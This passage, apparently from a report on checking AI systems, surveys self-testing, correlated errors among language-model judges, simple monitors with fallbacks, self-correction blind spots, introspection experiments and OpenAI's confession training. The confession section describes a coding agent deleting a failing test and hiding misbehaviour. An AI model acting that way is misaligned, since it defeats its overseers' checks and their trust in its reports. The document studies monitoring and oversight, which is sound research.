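This works only if the program is usually right, which a self-tester can establish without knowing the right answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes two tests. The first picks random pairs of inputs and checks that the program's answers to them add up to its answer for their sum. A program that multiplied by 9 instead of 7 would always pass this test, because multiplying by 9 is also linear. The second test therefore checks that adding 1 to the input adds 7 to the answer.

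The tester is less precise than the 1% in the example suggests. For multiplication with remainders, the version Warmbrand gives will almost certainly pass a program that is wrong on fewer than 1 in 864 inputs and fail one that is wrong on more than 1 in 16. Between those rates, it may do either. If the multiply-by-7 program were wrong on 1 input in 16, the corrector could fail up to 1.6% of the time with five tries, so it would need more.

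The method still relies on the additions, comparisons and random choices being right, though these are simpler than the function under test. The program's answer to an input must also not depend on when the program is called. If a chip overheats and gets everything wrong for a second, all five tries may fail together.

Most AI tasks have no equivalent of x + r. The corrector must be able to turn a question into other questions that look random, then use a formula to recover the original answer from the answers to those questions. Nobody can do this with a photograph of a pedestrian or a question about a refund. Rewording a question isn't enough, because a model that has learned something false about a drug will probably repeat it however the question is worded. Asking the same model to review its own answer has the same weakness. The matrix multiplications inside a model do have the right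 structure, apart from the rounding problem, but correct arithmetic can still produce a false answer.

### Common-cause failure

Without such mathematics, the usual way to check a result is to produce it twice, with different equipment or by different methods. This protects against independent failures, but in a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together.

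Suppose two monitors each fail on 1 occasion in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on 1 occasion in a million. But if 5% of each monitor's failures come from a shared power supply, both fail on about 1 occasion in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. A third monitor on the same supply would hardly help, because the supply's failures would affect it too.

Separate power supplies can remove that cause, but software written by separate people may still share mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently and the system takes a vote among the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.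 Each program passed 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

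Students who had never discussed the task made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot the case where the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistakes. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson claim only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

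A recent repetition with coding agents supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked 23 models to implement the same specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 48 versions that passed the first 200 tests, 27 never failed on the next million. But at least two versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. In the most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, many agents computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

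Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one very bad version, whose 10,469 failures were more than half the total for all 48. When two of the three versions made the same mistake, that mistake became the group's output. The study used only one specification, so the size of the benefit may differ for others.

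Testing can reveal dependence between versions, but it can't establish independence at the highest levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli make this argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To show with 95% confidence that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a joint failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine.

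### Correlated errors between language models

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so they may not be independent enough to check each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

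Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Whatever its cause, a shared mistake looks like agreement to a monitor. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, and that more accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing both the monitor and the model it checks with better ones could therefore make their remaining errors harder to catch. When one model judged another, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

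The effect on undetected errors is easy to calculate for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match. If each model is wrong on a share p of questions and their errors have a correlation ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always occur together), then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong, so no alarm | Models disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
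|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.39, the second model still catches more than half of the first model's errors, but the undetected error rate is 4.5 times what it would be if the models erred independently. The two models also disagree less often, so an operator who watches only the disagreements could mistake the correlation for better performance.

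The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who measured the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To express how much information a panel of k judges provides, Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes it is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

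Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel whose members' errors are positively and equally correlated.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Answers were marked against the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But on other tasks, where the panel was right about 90% of the time, it was still equivalent to only 2 to 2.5 independent votes.

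A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote those that were right. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges, and the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

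Tan and colleagues' findings look more encouraging, but they used a different measure. Llama repeated only 9.6% of the wrong answers that Qwen gave every time, counting those on questions that Llama got right. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and their models had to choose from a short list of wrong answers, which makes a match more likely.

An operator can allow for correlated errors by measuring the correlation on questions with known answers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measures it in the votes of 28 models on four tasks. The measurement helps the operator decide how many models must agree before the system accepts an answer, given the harm that a false acceptance or a false rejection would do.

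### A simple monitor with a fallback

Some systems, like the redesigned MCAS, can respond safely to a disagreement without identifying the faulty part. Knight and Leveson describe two that were in use in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The crew could still fly and land safely without it. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals near Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the signals red.

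Lui Sha, a computer scientist, generalised this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His design has a complex controller that performs well but may contain faults, a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers can verify, and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe, not whether the complex controller's decisions are good. It switches to the simple controller before it would be too late for that controller to keep the system safe.

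Suppose a learned program is driving a car at 20 metres a second, and the simple controller can only brake in a straight line. Switching controllers takes half a second, in which the car covers 10 metres. Braking at 5 metres per second squared then takes another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. The monitor must therefore hand over control while the nearest obstacle is more than 50 metres away. If it waited until the learned program had clearly made a mistake, for instance at 35 metres, the simple controller could no longer prevent a collision.

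The monitor needs only a few lines of code for this, so engineers can prove that the code is correct whatever the learned program does. They must also keep the two apart, for example on separate processors, so that the learned program can't overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processing time.

The proof covers the calculation but not the numbers that go into it. On ice, the car may brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 210 metres to stop. If the monitor measures distance with the same camera as the learned program, fog can hide an obstacle from both. A separate radar would remove that common cause of failure, although radar also has blind spots.

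The design also needs a safe fallback. Braking is usually safe for a car, but the Cruise taxi wrongly diagnosed a side collision and so pulled over, which did further harm. An aircraft in flight can't stop. For an agent that handles refunds, the monitor might be a rule that blocks any refund larger than the original payment, with a human clerk as the fallback. This rule limits the worst losses, but it will still allow a wrong refund within the limit.

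### Finding faults in the monitor

A failed monitor may go unnoticed for a long time because it has nothing to report while the system is healthy. A smoke alarm with a dead battery is as quiet as one that has detected no smoke. Regular testing limits how long a failed monitor can stay in service.

Suppose a monitor fails silently once every 100,000 hours on average. If engineers test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours, a failure will go unnoticed for about half a year on average. The monitor will be out of action about 8,760/(2 × 100,000) = 4.4% of the time. Testing it once a month reduces this to about 0.4%. These figures assume that the test reveals every failure, which some tests don't. For example, pressing the button on a smoke alarm may test only the battery and the siren, and miss a fault in the smoke sensor.

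In **fault injection**, engineers deliberately introduce a fault and see whether the monitor detects it. They might disconnect a sensor, flip a bit in memory, stop a heartbeat signal or have a tool return a false result. This tests the whole path from the fault through the alarm to the response. For example, if the monitor detects a frozen sensor but takes two seconds to switch to the fallback, the test will show the delay.

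Even if a monitor catches all 300 injected faults, its true miss rate could be as high as 1%, because a monitor with that miss rate has a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. This calculation assumes that the injected faults are a random sample of real ones, but engineers usually inject faults that are easy to create and that they have already thought of. The monitor that Dip and colleagues built for research databases was much less effective on types of fault they had not designed it for.

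### Diagnostic coverage

Safety engineers summarise how well a system detects its own failures with a single figure:

diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous failures / all dangerous failures

A dangerous failure is one that could cause harm if nobody responds to it. Harmless failures don't count on either line, because a system could otherwise raise its score by detecting many faults that don't matter. Take a machine's braking controller with these invented failure rates:

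| Dangerous failure | Per billion hours | Share detected | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor wire | 60 | 100% | 60 | 0 |
| Drifting sensor | 30 | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| Miscalculating processor | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | | 87 | 13 |

The diagnostic coverage is 87%. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, classifies coverage from 60% to just under 90% as low, and 99% or more as high. This controller already detects every broken wire, so better detection of them can't improve it, and nearly all the remaining danger comes from drift.

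Coverage depends on both the monitor and how common each failure is. If the sensors drift three times as often as the engineers assumed, coverage falls to 77% and the rate of undetected dangerous failures rises from 13 to 37 per billion hours, although the monitor hasn't changed. The calculation omits any failure that nobody has listed. On Qantas Flight 72, the faulty unit's built-in tests covered almost all potential faults, but not the one that led to the passengers' injuries.

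Engineers can estimate these rates for a wire or a pressure sensor because they have records of many identical parts. No comparable records exist for language model failures, and the mix of failures changes with every new model and task. Dubey's 96% detection rate, for example, applies only to the kind of task tested. An operator whose agents write legal summaries would have to collect and label failures in such summaries before quoting any coverage figure.

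## Language models checking themselves

Because there are no reliable failure rates for language models, users may ask the model itself whether something has gone wrong. Its reply is useful only if it can find mistakes by rereading its own answer or detect a disturbance in its internal computation even when the text looks normal.

### Early tests of self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that models could not reliably improve their answers to reasoning questions by reviewing them without outside feedback, and that a review sometimes made the results worse. Some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, but those answers aren't available in real use. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found no successful self-correction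 from prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

Reviewing its own answers can lower a model's accuracy even if it corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than it makes wrong of its right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it then corrects 4 of its 20 wrong answers (20%) but changes 8 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones (10%), its score falls to 76.

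A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it does not know the right answer, in which case more knowledge would help. Or it may know the answer but fail to use it, in which case a different prompt or different training might be enough.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two cases by showing models the same error in two places:

1. Take a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3".
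2. Put the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.
3. In a separate run, put the same wrong answer in the user's message and let the model reply.
4. Count how often the model reaches the right answer in each case.

If a model corrects the user's error but not the identical one in its own reply, it had the knowledge it needed. Tsui measures the gap as

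blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's reply. Its blind spot, the proportional drop in accuracy between the two cases, was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%.

Across 14 open models that don't write out their reasoning first, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy on each set of questions. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the reply.

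| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems with an inserted error | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 more complex problems with a genuine error by a model | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its replies and Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had average blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Most commercial models can't be tested this way because their providers don't let users write the start of a reply.

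Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Because every question in the benchmark contains an error, these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, the risk that Huang and colleagues identified.

The 64.5% is also not an estimate of how often models overlook their own mistakes in use, because someone else inserted the errors. Tsui also tested three small models on mistakes they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these mistakes appeared in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they certainly knew enough to catch that share. They may not have known how to correct the rest, so missing knowledge could be a bigger problem for small models than the blind spot.

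### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have little or no blind spot. The table shows average accuracy when the error is in the reply, for models that have both reasoning and non-reasoning versions.

| Model without reasoning | Accuracy | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
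| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% (phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% (reasoning on) |

Several reasoning models often begin their response to such an error with "Wait", so the added word may imitate this learned behavior. Most leading models now reason before answering, and the large blind spot mainly affects older models and newer ones with reasoning switched off.

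A model with a small blind spot treats an error in its own reply much as it treats one in the user's message, but it can still miss both. The recent coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated their chances of success even after reading the finished code.

### Why the blind spot arises

Tsui's main explanation is the training data. People who write example answers for a model usually write polished ones, without a mistake followed by a correction. In four of the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", and the example at the 95th percentile contained only one. In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words.

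To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, which suggests that it learned a habit rather than new facts. However, part of the reduction came from the model doing worse when the error was in the user's message, which also makes the ratio look better. On the trivial questions, its accuracy rose from 14% to 62% when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 80% to 68% when the error was in the user's message.

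The model's internal record of who is speaking also affects how well it corrects errors. Tsui subtracted the activations for an error in the user's message from those for the same error in the model's reply, and averaged the differences. Shifting Llama's activations towards the "user" side raised its accuracy on school maths errors in its reply from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. The shift towards "user" closed less than half of the gap. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

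The experiment can't show that the model recognises an error as its own because, as Tsui acknowledges, the design changes the speaker and the turn together. An error in the user's message is followed by a new turn, in which the model is expected to respond. After an error in its own reply, the model can stop.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They use a number ρ for how much a small disturbance grows as the model generates text, and claim that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" works only if its relative effect on the activations, a number from 0 to 1, is greater than

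(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The two claims are inconsistent. If ρ is 1.5, the threshold is −0.2, so any word would remove the blind spot. The threshold is positive only when ρ is below 1, where the theory predicts no blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions closely match measured blind spots in four models, but the theory can't explain why "Wait" works better than "However".

### Reviewing work in a fresh session

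If the conversation itself makes a model less critical of its work, reviewing the work in a new conversation might help. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work, including programs, technical documents and scripts for talks, each with five deliberate errors. The table shows the share of the 150 errors that each kind of review found, and the share of its reported errors that were among the 150. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

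| Review | What the reviewer could read | Errors found | Reports that matched an error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original request | The request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

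Reviewing in a fresh session was significantly better than reviewing twice in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than reviewing once in the same session (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had claimed a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song later found that most of the error descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Nobody could confirm that Claude had produced them, so Song excluded the run, and two of the three advantages were no longer significant.

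All four reviews missed more than 70% of the errors. The low match rates are harder to interpret. A program compared the reports with the list of deliberate errors, so it would have counted any genuine mistake Claude found that was not on the list as a false alarm.

The benefit of a fresh session in Song was much smaller than the blind spot might suggest. One possible reason is that Song asked for a review in every condition, while Tsui did not ask models to check the error in their reply. The request may provide most of the benefit that a new session would otherwise provide.

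### Injecting a concept into a model

A model that rereads its output can find only errors that appear in the text. It might detect an internal fault earlier if it has some access to its own activations. Models often describe their thoughts and feelings, but they learned from text in which people do the same, so these descriptions alone don't prove that they have such access.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created internal states whose content was known in advance. The method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) is called concept injection:

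1. Record the model's activations when the prompt is "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for many other words. What remains is a pattern that represents dust.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model answers, leaving the text of the prompt unchanged.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

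The order in the last step matters because a model that writes about dust before saying that it detects dust could have inferred this from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other seven production models did worse. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing injected. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

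As a monitor, this would have a miss rate of 80%, and 100 trials are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 3%.

Detection also depended on telling the model what to expect. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. Random patterns were harder to detect than concepts. Opus 4.1 reported them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much greater strength.

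Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a disturbance can defeat the check. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the word's pattern into the activations before it, Opus 4.1 more often said the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. The model was apparently comparing the word with its earlier activations, which the injection had altered.

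### Yes-or-no answers and locations

The injection might push a model towards answering "yes" without the model having detected anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Lindsey's.

In one experiment, researchers injected a concept while the model read one sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought, and measured how far the answer moved from "no" towards "yes". By this measure, accuracy reached 97.3% for the strongest injections at the first layer. They then made the same injections before questions whose answer is obviously "no", such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The shift towards "yes" was 3.19 logits for the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 for these other questions. Across all layers and strengths, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

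The 97.3% also counts shifts in the model's logits, not its answers. Without an injection, "no" was ahead by 3.96 logits, so a shift of 3.19 would on average still leave the model answering "no".

A general push towards answering "yes" can't help a model say where a disturbance is. Hahami and colleagues therefore gave Llama ten sentences, altered the activations for one, and asked which it was. Llama chose correctly in up to 88% of trials, against 10% by chance. When they altered the activations for two sentences by different amounts, it identified the one altered more in up to 83% of trials, against 50% by chance.

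These results held only for injections in the first few of the model's 32 layers. Injections in later layers left too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. The network also tends to return towards its normal activations after an injection, which weakens the evidence.

### Noise that carries no meaning

An injected concept makes related words more likely, which complicates any test that involves naming the concept. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this problem by using disturbances that have no meaning. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. At a rate of 50%, for example, 2, 4, 6 and 8 might become 4, 0, 12 and 0. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to every value.

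All eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, could identify which of two sentences had been disturbed. Accuracy reached about 80% or more in every model and 100% in most. To check that the disturbance didn't just make the model more likely to choose that sentence, the researchers also asked easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer at least 95% of the easy questions correctly. A model can therefore detect some disturbances before they do obvious harm.

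The researchers next showed each model a single sentence and asked whether anything had disturbed it. With no disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest usable strength, most models answered "yes" for at least 66% of sentences with dropout and at least 95.9% of those with noise. Further controls ruled out a general shift towards answering "yes". At the lowest strength, no model answered "yes" more than 16.2% of the time, so the weakest disturbances were almost indistinguishable from none.

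Training can also change how readily a model reports a disturbance. Olmo 3.1 32B located disturbances well but rarely answered "yes" when asked whether there was one. Fornasiere and colleagues traced this to a stage of training on human-style preferences, which made the model less likely to answer "yes" when uncertain but did not make it less sensitive to disturbances. An operator could wrongly conclude that the model had failed to detect the disturbance.

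Most models could not tell dropout from noise without labelled examples. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B showed some ability to do so, and that ability grew as the disturbance got stronger.

### Internal faults and strange inputs

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that models may be detecting only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's test, the trials with an injection were the only unusual ones, so a model could succeed without knowing anything about injections.

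A third condition, called "gaslight", uses the prompt's wording to push the model towards a concept without directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported these cases as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

An injection stands for an internal fault, while a strange prompt is an unusual input, so a model that confuses them may detect a problem but can't tell which kind it is.

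Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels that researchers calculated from their activations. In one test, the model had learned a fact, such as the capital of France, and then read a false statement that the capital was Rome. It had to predict which of three categories described how strongly its activations favoured each answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer. A simple classifier that received only representations of the words "France" and "Rome", taken before the model had processed them, was right 50% of the time. The model could have done as well by guessing from the words, without access to its later activations.

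One standard for introspection goes beyond accurate detection and requires a model to represent facts about its own states, not just react to them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could be very accurate without meeting this standard. This possibility is a serious objection to claims about self-awareness, but such a program could still be a good monitor.

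### How a disturbance becomes a report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. The model reads ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must name the position or answer "none", and only the first word of its answer counts. The table averages results across six ways of labelling the positions.

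| Model | Correct position named | False alarms with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The results depended heavily on the labels. With digits in a shuffled order, Llama raised false alarms in 87% of trials without an injection. The test also used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy on a random selection would probably be lower.

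Zou and colleagues swapped parts of the computation between runs with and without an injection and found two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports a disturbance, and "router" heads influence which position it names. When the researchers reset 32 gate heads to their normal values, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried information about the location. Those 32 heads were 3% to 4% of the total, so a fault in a small part of the network could stop the model from reporting a disturbance.

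Zou and colleagues don't accept that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on that change and doesn't simply translate it into words. They disagree with Singh and colleagues mainly about what "introspection" should mean. The false alarms in the table matter for a monitor under either definition.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how hard it is to find a disturbance. They injected a strong pattern at the first layer of OLMo 3 32B while it read one of nine sentences. At different stages of the model's training, they compared its answers with those of a linear probe trained on its activations.

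| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the location was easy to read from the activations, but the model could not report it. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. A disturbance of this size leaves a trace because of how the network passes information along, and finding it takes little insight into the model's own workings. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on this task doesn't show that a model can explain its reasoning or judge its answers.

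The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the layer, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when an injection of the same strength moved from the first layer to the seventh. An operator with access to the activations may therefore do better to use a probe than to ask the model. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it had learned from 288 labelled examples of this kind of disturbance and the model had none.

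### How artificial disturbances compare with natural faults

These experiments all used artificial faults. They altered every word of a sentence, or a chosen position, with a known pattern, and in most of them the model was told to look for it. Lindsey calls the setting unnatural and says it is unclear how the results carry over to ordinary conditions.

Hardware errors can affect far fewer values than dropout does. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues on faulty servers, fewer than 1 in 60,000 attention values were wrong on most machines. Six of the eight models tested by Fornasiere and colleagues could not locate dropout until it removed at least 10% of the values in the attention and other main outputs of every layer, a proportion about 6,000 times as high. The comparison is only rough, because a flipped bit can make one value enormous, while dropout changes many values moderately. Testing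 models on a server known to be faulty would be more informative.

The direction of the disturbance may matter as much as its size. Zou and colleagues found that their models could not locate random patterns of the same size as the injected concepts. Fornasiere and colleagues' models easily located random noise, but the two studies disturbed different parts of the network over different amounts of text. A hardware error need not resemble a concept, so a model that scores well on injected concepts might still miss a hardware error.

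Some software faults never disturb the model's activations. In one of the three faults Anthropic found in its servers, the program dropped the most probable token after the model finished its computation. The experiment closest to this fault is the one with the unwanted word "bread", in which the model compared a word in its reply with what it would have said.

If a model learned a false belief from its training data, such as the wrong target for a drug, its activations when it repeats the error are normal for that model, so there is no disturbance to sense. Sensing a disturbance is therefore only weakly linked to judging an answer, though the two may share some mechanisms. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that components involved in reporting artificial disturbances also help models report signals that arise in their own processing,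 with moderate transfer from one to the other.

### Training models to report their failures

Developers can also train a model to report on itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) found that training can make models much smaller than Lindsey's detect injected patterns reliably. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may create a new mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. Such a mechanism is acceptable in an alarm for a known fault, but it may not detect other faults. A model can also detect a disturbance without resisting it, as in work by Rivera and Africa that Zou and colleagues cite.

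In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a broader kind of report. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession", a separate account of whether it followed its instructions in letter and in spirit.

The main innovation is how training rewards the model. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test, and a grader that doesn't notice gives it 1 point for finishing the task. If admitting the deletion reduced the score to 0, training would teach the agent to hide it. OpenAI scores the confession only for honesty and never lets that score affect the reward for the main answer. The agent keeps its point for the task and can earn another by admitting what it did.

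The researchers tested the model on kinds of task that were not in this training, including ones designed to provoke invented facts, broken instructions, hidden goals and cheating on tests. The confession often revealed problems that the main answer concealed, and training modestly improved the honesty of confessions. OpenAI reported that, on average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

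That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved, so it is not the miss rate (the share of failures that the model hid). The miss rate would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in only 10%. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so these rates may not hold in ordinary use.

The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. Judges often accept confident claims of success, and if the grader similarly accepts a convincing false account, training could reward dishonesty. OpenAI's results give the assumption some support, especially for serious misbehaviour, which is also easier for a grader to recognise.

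A confession can include only what the model recognises as a failure. An agent can admit that it knowingly deleted a test, but if it received only half of a sales table and added it up correctly, it has no reason to think its total is wrong. A confession also comes after the main answer, so an operator who wants to prevent harm must delay any irreversible action until someone has read the confession.
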